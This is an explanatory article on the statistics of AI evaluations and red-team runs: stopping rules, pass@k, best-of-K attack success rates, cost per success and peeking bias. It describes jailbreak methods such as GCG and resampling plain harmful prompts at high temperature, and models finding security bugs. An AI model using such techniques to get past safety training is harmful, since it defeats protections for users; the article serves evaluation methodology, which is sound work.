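# Stopping, extending and repeating AI evaluations and red-team runs

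## Runs whose length depends on their results

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or will do. Red-teaming is an evaluation in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. Language models respond with some randomness, so the same request can fail ninety-nine times and work on the hundredth. Testers therefore try many times and count how many attempts work. That count depends on the model and on when the testers stop, which many of them decide while watching the results come in.

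Suppose a model produces a certain harmful output in 1 attempt out of 100. Three evaluators test it, and all count their results correctly. The first makes 100 attempts, as she had planned, gets the output once and reports a rate of 1%. The second stops at the first harmful output, which comes on the 30th attempt, and reports 1 in 30, or 3.3%. The third works in batches of 20, up to a maximum of five batches. After each batch he calculates the success rate across all his attempts so far, and he stops if it has reached 5%, a level he finds worrying. He gets no harmful outputs in the first batch and two in the second, and reports 2 in 40, or 5%.

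The following terms have fixed meanings from here on. An attempt is one scored try at a task or an attack, ending in success or failure. "Success" means that the tester got what they were trying for, even if the result is unwelcome. The grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether an attempt succeeded. A run is a series of attempts by one evaluator under one set of conditions. The per-attempt success rate, written p, is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, here 0.01. An interim look is an analysis of the results before the run is over. The third evaluator took one after every batch, and the second in effect took one after every attempt.

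A run's stopping rule, written or not, determines when the run ends. *Beyond Binomial and Negative Binomial* (2018) defines it formally as the probability of continuing after any given number of successes and attempts. For the first evaluator, that probability is 1 until attempt 100 and then 0, regardless of the number of successes, while for the second it is 1 until the first success and then 0, regardless of the number of attempts.

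Evaluators depart from a planned length in three ways. They stop early because the results already look clear, they extend the run by adding attempts, time or compute because of the results so far (adaptive extension), or they repeat it, starting afresh until some run gives the result they wanted. Statisticians call it "optional stopping" whenever someone looks at the results before deciding whether to stop. Repeating deserves its own name because an evaluator who repeats a run can leave the earlier failures out of the denominator, while one who extends it keeps them in. If the third evaluator had treated his five batches as separate runs and published the best one, he would have reported a rate of 5% or more 63% of the time.

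### What a run of fixed length can tell

The first evaluator's plan is the simplest to analyse. If every attempt has the same p and no attempt affects another, the number of successes k in n attempts follows the binomial distribution:

P(k successes) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k successes among n attempts. With n = 100 and p = 0.01, a run has no success 37% of the time (that is 0.99¹⁰⁰). It has exactly one success another 37% of the time, two 18%, three 6%, and four or more about 2%. So over a third of the evaluators who do precisely what she did will find nothing at all. The assumption of independence is a real one, too. Attempts on closely related tasks tend to succeed or fail together, and then 100 attempts carry less information than the formula supposes.

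A confidence interval puts a range around the estimate. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (Cousins, 2018), written for physicists, describes the interval as containing every value of p for which the observed count would not have been extreme. For one success in 100 attempts, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval, from 1927) runs from about 0.2% to 5.4%. The 95% is the method's coverage, which is how often its intervals contain the true value over many repetitions of the same kind of run.

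Coverage can fall below its nominal level even when nobody looks at the results early. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests whose true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 attempts, the textbook 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Coverage is much lower when successes are rare. At a true success rate of 1%, about 37% of 100-attempt runs have no successes and give an interval from 0 to 0, which excludes the true rate, so coverage is about 63%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend alongside Bayesian ones, has about 92% coverage in the same case. In simulations with only 15 pass-or-fail results, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found 96% coverage for the 95% Wilson interval and 69% for a 95%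 bootstrap interval, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results.

Evaluators use a test to answer a narrower question. Suppose a developer has promised that p is no higher than 0.01, and the evaluator will dispute the promise if she sees four or more successes in 100 attempts. If p is exactly 0.01, she will wrongly dispute the promise 1.8% of the time. This is the test's false-positive rate, the probability of finding an effect when there is none. With a threshold of three successes the rate would be 7.9%, so she needs a threshold of four to stay under the customary 5%. The p-value (a different quantity from p) applies the same idea to a single result. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the promise is true.

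A guarantee about a method's coverage or false-positive rate, such as a 5% false-positive rate, holds only for the design it was built for. This is the central point of *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha's (2026) review of a decade of statistical reform. In one of their simulations, evaluators who checked up to 100 times and stopped at the first p-value under 0.05 got a false positive in 37.6% of studies.

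A planned extension can affect whether a result is significant even if the extension never happens. In *The Likelihood Principle*, Berger and Wolpert (1988) imagine a scientist who brings a statistician 100 observations and a test statistic of 2.0, just past the usual 5% cut-off of 1.96. The statistician asks what the scientist would have done had the result fallen short, and the scientist admits he would have taken another 100 observations. That plan had two chances of a false alarm, so the cut-off that holds the overall rate at 5% is 2.18, and the result no longer passes. Berger and Wolpert tell the story to show how odd this reasoning looks, but they concede that anyone who relies on error rates has to ask the question. This is awkward for red-team runs, because what the team would have done next is an unwritten part of the stopping rule, and usually only the team knows it.

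### The same likelihood, different error rates

The likelihood is the probability of the observed result, read as a function of p. It shows how well each candidate value of p accounts for what happened. Suppose the second evaluator's first success had come on attempt 100 instead of attempt 30. She and the first evaluator would then both have one success in 100 attempts, and their likelihoods would be:

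- fixed run of 100: 100 · p · (1 − p)⁹⁹
- stop at the first success: p · (1 − p)⁹⁹

The factor of 100 arises because the one success in a fixed run could have fallen on any of the 100 attempts, while in the other run it had to be the last. That factor is the same for every p, so it cancels when we compare values of p. Under either rule, the data favour p = 0.01 over p = 0.05 by about 12 to 1.

The third evaluator's rule also changes only the constant in the likelihood. A fixed run of 40 attempts with two successes has likelihood 780 · p² · (1 − p)³⁸. His run has likelihood 190 · p² · (1 − p)³⁸, because both successes had to fall in the second batch; a single success in the first would have ended the run. Berger and Wolpert give the general reason. The probability of a whole sequence of results is the product of the probabilities of the separate attempts, times a factor that does not depend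 on p and is 1 if the rule stops there and 0 if it does not. The argument holds only if the decision to stop depends on p solely through the results. It does not cover an evaluator who quits because the developer has privately told her that the attack no longer works.

The stopping rule still affects how often a method errs. A likelihood compares values of p using only the run that happened, but an error rate is calculated for one value of p over all the runs that could have happened, and the stopping rule determines which runs those are and how probable each is. All three evaluators report successes divided by attempts, but when p is 0.01 they differ in how often they report a rate of 5% or more. The first does so in about one in 300 runs, because it takes at least five successes in 100 attempts. The second does so in 18% of runs, because she needs her success to come within the first 20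 attempts. The third does so in 20% of runs, mostly because one success in his first batch is already 5%.

P-values also depend on the stopping rule, which can move a result across a significance threshold. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) works through the standard classroom case, 3 successes in 12 attempts, as evidence that the success rate is below one half. The p-value is 0.073 if the plan was to make 12 attempts, and 0.033 if the plan was to stop at the third success. The likelihoods under the two plans differ only by a constant factor, but the p-values differ because the unseen results that count as "at least as extreme" are different under each plan.

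According to the likelihood principle, two results with proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusions about p, which would make the stopping rule irrelevant once the data are in. Statisticians still dispute whether the principle is right and whether it lets a Bayesian ignore the stopping rule. *Strong Likelihood Principle* (2026), for example, objects that the two sampling plans carry different amounts of information about p even where their likelihoods are proportional. Nobody disputes the arithmetic, though, and a reader who relies on a stated coverage or false-positive rate needs to know the stopping rule.

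### Why evaluators leave the length open

Evaluators often have good reasons for not setting the number of attempts in advance and sticking to it, although that would be the obvious remedy.

One is money, because many current evaluations have the model work as an agent, using tools over many steps, and a single attempt can be long. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, notes that single tasks in some agentic benchmarks use hundreds of US dollars' worth of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. At $200 an attempt, the first evaluator's run would cost $20,000 and give her no useful result in more than a third of cases. *Optimal stopping*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body where Pilditch works and which tests advanced models, reports that some frontier evaluations use hundreds of millions of tokens and that fast release cycles leave less time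 to run them. An evaluation is much less useful if it finishes after the model is already in public use.

A fixed length also suits some purposes badly. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer debugging a model needs only a rough score, while someone choosing between two close contenders may need every example available. Using the results of 206 models on a public leaderboard, they found that an evaluator willing to accept a margin of 2.5 points either way could have saved 80% of the cost. They warn against simply watching the score and stopping when it looks settled, which they call "peeking", because it invalidates ordinary p-values and confidence intervals.

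Stopping early is riskiest where safety testers most want a reliable answer. Pilditch gives the example of a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts, where the one success that matters may come after the estimate seems settled. Some testers therefore extend runs instead. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved around 8% of the tasks in one of its cybersecurity suites only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On a harder exercise, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI and the security company Irregular had already raised their limits on some private tests, to 50 million tokens and 1,000 turns respectively, because lower limits risked missing what newer models could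 do.

Adding attempts under the same conditions gives a better estimate of the success rate p, but giving each attempt a bigger budget can raise p itself. An evaluator who makes 60 attempts at 2 million tokens each, sees no successes, and then makes 40 more at 50 million should therefore report two separate runs rather than one run of 100 attempts.

The last reason to extend a run is that a real attacker has no fixed stopping point. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, an attacker who keeps trying has a 95% chance of at least one success within 300 attempts and a 99% chance within 459, and can ignore the failures. Falling token prices make persistence cheaper for attackers as well as for the team. A fixed run of 100 attempts that finds nothing can be a sound measurement, but the team may still want to continue because an attacker would.

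## Deciding what the run is meant to show

A stopping rule that is sound for one claim can invalidate another, so whether a team may keep running attempts until one succeeds depends on what it wants to claim. In the earlier example, a model produces a harmful output in 1 attempt out of 100. One team may only want to show that the output is possible, another may want to estimate the 1% rate, and a third may want to know what an attacker could get with $500.

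| Claim | May the team search until it succeeds? | What the report must give |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: the model can produce this output | Yes | The output, the conditions, how the team confirmed it, the number of attempts |
| Per-attempt rate: the model produces it in a share p of attempts | Not if the team then reports successes divided by attempts | Successes, attempts, the stopping rule |
| Success within K attempts | Yes, up to a K that the team set beforehand | K, the number of prompts, what varied between attempts |
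| Expected cost or effort to a success | Yes, if every failure stays in the total | Total spending, successes, the limit on each attempt |
| Comparison with a threshold or another model | Only if the threshold or the comparison is itself about one of the claims that allow it | The quantity compared, with the same K, budget and grader on both sides |

A run that stops at its first success can be used to estimate p, but only with a formula other than successes divided by attempts.

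### When one success is enough

An existence claim is the claim that a system can produce a behaviour, however rarely. One genuine example proves it, no matter how many attempts failed first. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise how red teams use numbers, but they accept red teaming for this purpose as an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticisms.

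Security researchers routinely search this way. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe setting a new Anthropic model to look for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Over about a thousand attempts, the model found, among other things, a 27-year-old bug that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. The number of attempts doesn't affect whether the bug is real.

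The weak point of such a search is the grading. A thousand attempts give the grader a thousand chances to mistake a failure for a success, so the check must almost never make that mistake. Carlini and colleagues mostly looked for memory errors, which a standard tool detects very reliably. They sent the makers of Firefox 112 bugs that an earlier model had found, and all of them were real. A red team judging whether an answer about chemistry is truly dangerous has no check that reliable.

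An existence claim also doesn't establish how often the behavior occurs. "The model can do this" is true whether the model does it in half of all attempts or one in a million. Nor does the claim establish that an attack that worked once will work again when replayed.

### From one attempt to many

Success within K attempts is the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, all K fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, and so

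P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

| p | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 32.4% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 98.1% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 65.1% | 99.997% | over 99.999% |

While K times p is small, the chance of at least one success is roughly K times p. As K grows, that chance levels off near 1 and real differences between models disappear. At 392 attempts, a number from a published comparison discussed below, models with p = 0.01 and p = 0.1 will both almost certainly misbehave at least once, though the second is ten times as likely to misbehave in any one conversation.

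A real test uses many prompts, each with its own p, so putting the average p into the formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose an attacker makes 392 attempts at each of 100 prompts, and the average p is 0.01. If every prompt has p = 0.01, the attacker will succeed on about 98 of them. If ten prompts have p = 0.1 and the rest have p = 0, the attacker will succeed on ten. If one prompt always works and the others never do, the attacker will succeed on one, however long the attack goes on. With a single attempt per prompt, the expected success rate is 1% in all three cases.

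The effect is large in real data. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's Codex on 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. If p had been 0.288 for every problem, 100 attempts would have solved them all, but p was near zero for many of them.

That tail determines how fast success grows with K. On any one prompt, the chance of having had no success falls exponentially with K. Earlier work found that the average success rate across prompts approaches 100% much more slowly, as a power of K. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the easy prompts break early and leave the ones with tiny p. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the shortfall from 100% shrinks like K⁻ᵇ exactly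 when the density of prompts near p = 0 behaves like pᵇ⁻¹. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of prompts still unbroken after K attempts is 1/(K + 1), or about 1% after 100. If every prompt had p = 0.5, the average p would be the same, but the unbroken share after 100 attempts would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

They checked this on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. One model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, had shown no power law. This fitted the theory, because attackers had broken every prompt within the budget, so there was no tail of hard prompts.

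This is awkward for anyone planning a run, because the prompts that matter most to a patient attacker are the ones where a short run sees only failures. A hundred attempts at a prompt with p = 0.001 produce nothing 90% of the time, just as they would if p were zero. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, get round this by pooling the prompts. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the success counts. If S(n) is the share of prompts broken within n attempts, the share for a larger K is then approximately

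S(K) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n/K)^α

where a small α means that many prompts sit close to zero. Suppose 100 attempts each have broken 60% of the prompts. With α = 0.4 the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%, and with α = 0.1 it is 68%. In their experiments, forecasts for 1,000 attempts made from 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for a simpler method.

That is a big saving, but a Beta distribution can't represent a group of prompts whose chance of breaking is exactly zero. The formula therefore assumes that every prompt eventually breaks, which a safety team may be hoping to disprove. Feng and colleagues also point out that the fitted α applies only to one combination of attack, model, grader and prompt set.

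### Estimating it: pass@k

Evaluators of coding models call success within K attempts pass@k. The obvious way to measure it is to make k attempts at each problem and count the problems solved, but this is noisy, because all that work yields one yes or no per problem. Chen and colleagues instead make n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

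for each problem before averaging over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts from the n that contain no success.

Suppose a run of 200 attempts at one prompt has two successes, and the evaluator wants to estimate the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. A random half of the 200 attempts misses both successes with probability (100/200) × (99/199), about 25%, so the pass@k estimate is 75%. The plug-in estimate, which puts the observed rate of 1% into 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, is 63%. If p is 0.01, then 63% is correct, but only because this run had exactly the expected number of successes. Over many such runs, the pass@k estimates average 63%, while the plug-in estimates average 55%. This is because 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ flattens as p rises, so having too few successes lowers the plug-in estimate by more than having equally many extra successes raises it.

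The pass@k estimate is unbiased only if n was chosen in advance, so it is biased for a run that stopped at its first success. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that the n attempts must be independent samples for the same prompt, and that n must be reasonably large compared with k. It criticises evaluators who set n to the number of test cases run on a single program.

Using pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise a success. A later version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the problem's own tests picked the best one, but only 44.5% when Chen and colleagues picked the one to which the model had given the highest average probability. Someone breaking into a server knows at once when an attempt has worked, but someone who wants synthesis instructions and cannot tell good ones from bad is closer to the second case, where no test is available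 to pick the best attempt.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, object that pass@k ranks models unstably when n is small. They gave 11 models 80 attempts at every question in several mathematics competitions and measured how many attempts it took for the ranking to settle. On one competition, the ranking settled after an average of 69.5 attempts with the best pass@k variant and 44.2 with their Bayesian estimate. On another, the averages were 48.5 and 27.1. The instability is real, and it is worst when k is close to n, where each question again contributes little more than a yes or no.

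However, the size of the gap partly reflects how the comparison was set up. A ranking counted as settled when it matched the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 attempts, and the Bayesian estimate, with no prior information, always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. The simulations with known success rates also treated the average rate as the truth. An evaluator who cares about success within 100 attempts may want a different ranking.

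*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32, because a larger k makes it more likely that a model will reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and makes models harder to tell apart. This is good advice for a mathematics test, but it applies poorly to red-teaming, where a harmful output is still harmful if the model produced it by chance.

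### Comparing one attempt with 392

An attack success rate is the reported share of attack goals achieved, and its meaning depends on how many attempts each goal was allowed. Chouldechova and colleagues show the problems that arise when researchers forget this, first in a 2023 comparison of two jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model past its safety training). Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) runs 500 optimisation steps on a string of characters to add to the harmful request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Generation Exploitation's inventors reported success rates against Llama 2 13B Chat of 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

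For GCG, they generated one response per request, using the final string. For Generation Exploitation, they generated 392 responses per request, 8 under each of 49 settings. A scoring model then chose the most promising response, and they counted a success if the grader accepted it. As the table above shows, an attack with a p of 0.01 has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the strings it produces along the way.

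They then repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat with the original 100 prompts, taking 49 responses per prompt under each setting to separate the effect of the setting from the effect of repetition. They also tried higher temperatures, which make the output more random. On the 13B model, the one-shot success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. Higher temperature lowered the probability of success per attempt for many prompts but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above zero. The average hardly changed, but 49 attempts were enough for those small probabilities to produce successes.

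Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the high success rate comes from repetition combined with more random output, not from the settings themselves. This explanation fits the 13B model better than the 7B model, whose one-shot success rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings partly explain the smaller model's high rate.

Their third case concerns whether elaborate jailbreaks work better than sending the unmodified prompt repeatedly. Another group had compared 17 jailbreaks, each with about 50 attempts per prompt, against the unmodified prompt sent once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at temperature 2.0, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. In the original study, the best jailbreak had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%.

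The 83% and the 88% come from different graders, so their ranking is uncertain. Repeated attempts also make false successes more likely. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, 50 harmless responses will produce at least one false success about 40% of the time. Many of the 160 prompts were also barely harmful, such as one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Even so, there is little evidence that a jailbreak helps if it does not clearly beat 50 plain requests, so anyone who introduces one with a best-of-50 score should run this baseline.

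A many-attempt rate is still legitimate. Feng and colleagues defend it on the grounds that a one-shot rate understates a persistent attacker's chances. This justifies choosing a large K, but not comparing one attack's result at a large K with another's result from a single try.

Comparing two attacks at the same number of attempts, K, may not settle which is stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes random changes to the prompt did worse than a rival called ADV-LLM at one attempt but better by 15. The ranking depends on how long the attacker persists, so a fair comparison plots both attacks' success rates across a range of K.

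### What a success costs

The number of attempts, k, is an awkward way to describe an attacker's limits, because most attackers have a budget and the price of each attempt determines how many they can make. The security company Irregular therefore proposes expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. At $1 an attempt and p = 0.01, the expected cost is $100.

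Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two real cases. On a challenge about a misused cryptographic scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts. Each attempt cost $3.81 on average, so a success cost $224. On a harder challenge, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, the success rate was 4.16% at $40.18 per attempt, or about $965 per success. Many criminals can afford $965, so these low success rates are less reassuring than they sound.

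The total cost has to include failed attempts. On the harder challenge, successful attempts cost only $7.15 on average, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing attempt uses its whole allowance. In the OpenBSD search, the attempt that found the bug cost under $50, but the thousand attempts together cost nearly $20,000, and Carlini and colleagues say the smaller figure makes sense only in hindsight. The same search also turned up several dozen other findings, so $20,000 overstates the cost of a typical finding, and the cost per success depends on which findings count as successes.

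Attackers' costs also vary widely around the average. In the $1 example, half of all attackers succeed within $69, but a 95% chance of success takes about $300. The evaluator's estimate of the average is rougher still, since after one success in 100 attempts, the Wilson interval for p puts the expected cost between roughly $18 and $500.

The token or turn limit on each attempt also affects the cost per success. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that this cost first falls and then rises as the limit increases. Very few attempts succeed under a tight limit, while a loose one lets hopeless attempts keep adding to the cost. AISI suggests calculating the cost per success at several limits and finding the lowest, since using one arbitrary limit can make an attack look more expensive than it is.

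An attack that rarely succeeds is still affordable when attempts are cheap and failures have no consequences. Irregular has in mind criminals who attack many systems at once and do not care which one they breach. A state agency attacking one closely watched target has more to lose, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders and close the route for good. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit, which is why stable ones are valuable. But while developing the exploit, an attacker with a private copy of the target's software can fail a thousand times without anyone noticing.

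### Thresholds and rival models

Many decisions about a model depend on comparing its results with a set limit or with another model's results. If the claim is that no tester could make the model do something, an evaluator can search until she succeeds, because one success refutes it. She can't use the same stopping rule to test a limit on the success rate. Suppose the developer promises that the success rate per attempt, p, is at most 0.01, and it is exactly 0.01. If she stops at her first success and divides one by the number of attempts, she will report a rate above the limit in 63% of runs, because any success before the 100th attempt gives a rate above 0.01.

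Comparing two models by their success rates can take far more attempts than people expect. In one simulation by Hariri and colleagues, two imaginary models had average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% over 30 questions. It took 199 attempts at each question to rank them correctly about 95% of the time.

Current reports often mix the types of claim. Cheng and colleagues give the best level reached in three attempts on one benchmark and the best of eight on another, so a model's scores on the two are not comparable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports two measures for OpenAI's model, which succeeded 59% of the time on average over ten long attack scenarios and at least once in nine of them. Someone worried about dependable misuse needs the average, while someone worried about a patient attacker needs the number of scenarios in which the model succeeded at least once, together with the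 number of attempts each scenario got.

Cost comparisons need the same care. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* compared that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per success was about the same or slightly higher. For GPT-6 Astra, Irregular reported that successful attempts cost much less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same token price. That comparison leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Astra also succeeded more often, so its cost per success is probably lower too, but the cost of successful attempts alone doesn't show by how much.

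## How peeking, extending and re-running distort results

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model's pass rate differs from the old one's. She gives each model the same number of tasks and divides the difference between their pass rates by its standard error to get a test statistic, z. If z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, she reports a difference. When the two models are equally good, this test gives a false positive 5% of the time if she runs it only once, at the end.

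### Repeated checks

If she also checks at the halfway point and stops there if z has already passed the cut-off, the false-positive rate rises to about 8%. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated these rates in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), for equally spaced checks with the same cut-off each time. *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, quotes their results for up to 1,000 checks.

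| Number of checks | False-positive rate | Rate if every check used only new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | over 99.9% |

The real rates are lower than those in the last column because each check reuses all the earlier data. A run that looks unremarkable at one check will probably look unremarkable at the next.

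Five checks already nearly triple the error rate, so the inflation becomes noticeable well before the very large number of tests that Armitage and colleagues had asked about. Simulations of other kinds of data show similar inflation. Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, simulated 10,000 trials of a useless treatment and got about 14% false positives with five checks. A freeCodeCamp tutorial on testing AI product features reports 30.2% with a check every day for 30 days, against 4.2% with a single check at the end. Klim McPherson explained the problem to doctors in a two-page note in 1974, but stricter cut-offs for interim checks became normal in drug trials only around the end of the 1990s, according to Gluud and Thorlund (2025) in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

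Harmful outputs are often too rare for z to be reliable, but peeking also raises the error rate of tests that use exact counts. The evaluator who needed four successes in 100 attempts to dispute the developer's promise that p is at most 0.01 was wrong 1.8% of the time when p was exactly 0.01. If she instead checks after every 20 attempts, and disputes the promise as soon as the count would be significant for a fixed run of that length, she needs two successes in 20 attempts, three in 40, 60 or 80, or four in 100. With the same p, she is wrong 5.8% of the time, more than three times as often.

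With no limit on the number of checks, a false positive is certain to come eventually. Suppose the first evaluator checks after 100 tasks, then 10,000, then a million, and so on. At each check the old results are only 1% of the data, so the check is almost a fresh test with its own 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of getting through m such checks without one is roughly 0.95ᵐ, which shrinks towards zero as m grows. Extra checks in between can only raise the chance of a false positive. A stricter cut-off delays the false positive but doesn't prevent it if the cut-off stays the same at every check. Real budgets run out long before a false positive becomes close to certain, and nearly half of all runs get through 1,000 equally spaced checks without one.

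Peeking also distorts confidence intervals, because the usual 95% interval for the difference excludes zero exactly when z passes 1.96. With five checks, at least one of the five intervals misses the true difference in 14% of runs. An evaluator who stops when an interval excludes zero will publish that interval. *CELEUS* (2026), which proposes a method for stopping model evaluations early, warns that some existing tools have the same problem. They keep updating an interval and stop once it is narrow enough, so their stated coverage may not hold.

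Stopping once the confidence interval reaches a target width works especially badly when successes are rare and the interval is calculated with the textbook formula. If the true success rate is 1%, the first 20 attempts all fail 82% of the time. The interval then runs from 0 to 0, which meets any target width, so the run stops and reports a rate of exactly 0%.

### Stopping while the count is low, or high

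An evaluator can distort a rate without running a significance test at all. Suppose a developer and a critic each test the model that produces a harmful output in 1 attempt out of 100. Both look at the results after every 100 attempts and make at most 500. The developer stops as soon as the observed rate is below 1%, and the critic stops as soon as it is above 1%. Both count every attempt they made. Over many such runs, this is what they would find:

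| | Developer | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs stopped early | 63% | 52% |
| Average reported rate, runs stopped early | 0.25% | 1.97% |
| Average reported rate, runs that reached 500 attempts | 1.33% | 0.70% |
| Average reported rate, all runs | 0.65% | 1.36% |
| All successes divided by all attempts | 1.00% | 1.00% |

The critic's average is about twice the developer's for the same model, and neither has to be dishonest for this to happen. A developer who feels that a clean first batch is conclusive, but that a bad one calls for more data, is following the developer's rule without having written it down.

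A false positive and an exaggerated estimate are separate errors, and a run can have one without much of the other. Suppose two models each have a true pass rate of 50%. If an evaluator gets a false positive after 100 tasks per model, the apparent gap is at least 14 percentage points. If she gets it after 100,000 tasks per model, the gap may be only 0.4 points. She is wrong to report a difference either way, but the second estimate is close to the true gap of zero.

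More often, the false-positive rate is controlled but the effect is still exaggerated. Stricter cut-offs at the interim checks can bring the false-positive rate back to 5%, but the run still stops early only when the difference happens to look large. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million drug trials, each with one interim check and a strict cut-off of 2.782. Among the trials that stopped early, 89% overstated the benefit, and the true benefit was typically about two thirds of the observed one. Moving the cut-off anywhere between 2 and 3 made almost no difference.

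The number of events did make a difference, meaning the heart attacks, strokes and other outcomes that the drug was supposed to prevent. It took about 250 events to bring the typical overstatement below 5 percentage points. That number depends on Liu and Garrison's assumptions about how well drugs work, so it doesn't carry over to AI evaluations. But the equivalent of an event in a red-team run is a harmful output, and 100 attempts at p = 0.01 produce one on average, so a run with many attempts can still have very few events.

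*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a coding agent that has failed to fix a bug does better on a second try if it can read the transcript of the first. With results for 46 of the 75 bugs, the transcript appeared to raise the share of failures fixed by 18.6 percentage points (p = 0.007). With all 75, the gain was 9.4 points (p = 0.24). Stopping at 46 would have produced a statistically significant result and an estimate about twice as large. Chance may not explain the whole drop, because the later bugs may have differed from the earlier ones.

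### Evidence from trials that stopped early

Medicine has the best real data on this, because many trials stop early when a treatment looks clearly beneficial, while other trials of the same question do not. Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, collected 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit and 424 that had not, covering 63 questions. The reviewers who decided which trials matched did not know the results. For each question, the team compared the relative risk (the risk of the bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it) between the two groups of trials.

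The relative risk in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the others, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.77. Where ordinary trials found that a treatment cut the risk by 20%, stopped trials would typically find a cut of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the ordinary trials taken together showed no significant benefit. The large gaps came from stopped trials with fewer than 500 events. Once Bassler and colleagues took the number of events into account, having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference to the gap.

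The statisticians Goodman, Berry and Wittes replied in a letter to the journal that the comparison was unfair because Bassler and colleagues had sorted the trials by their results. Trials with large effects stop early, so the remaining trials have smaller effects on average, even if the full set is centred on the true effect. They held that a subset selected by its results can't be called biased, that averaging all the trials corrects for the extremes, and that leaving out the stopped trials would create a real bias.

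The critic's runs in the table above follow this pattern. His early-stopped runs average 1.97% and his completed runs average 0.70%, but the correct rate is 1%, which is all his successes divided by all his attempts. The ratio between the two groups, nearly 3 to 1, therefore overstates how wrong the stopped runs are. A plain average of his reported rates is also too high, at 1.36%, because it doesn't weight each run by its number of attempts.

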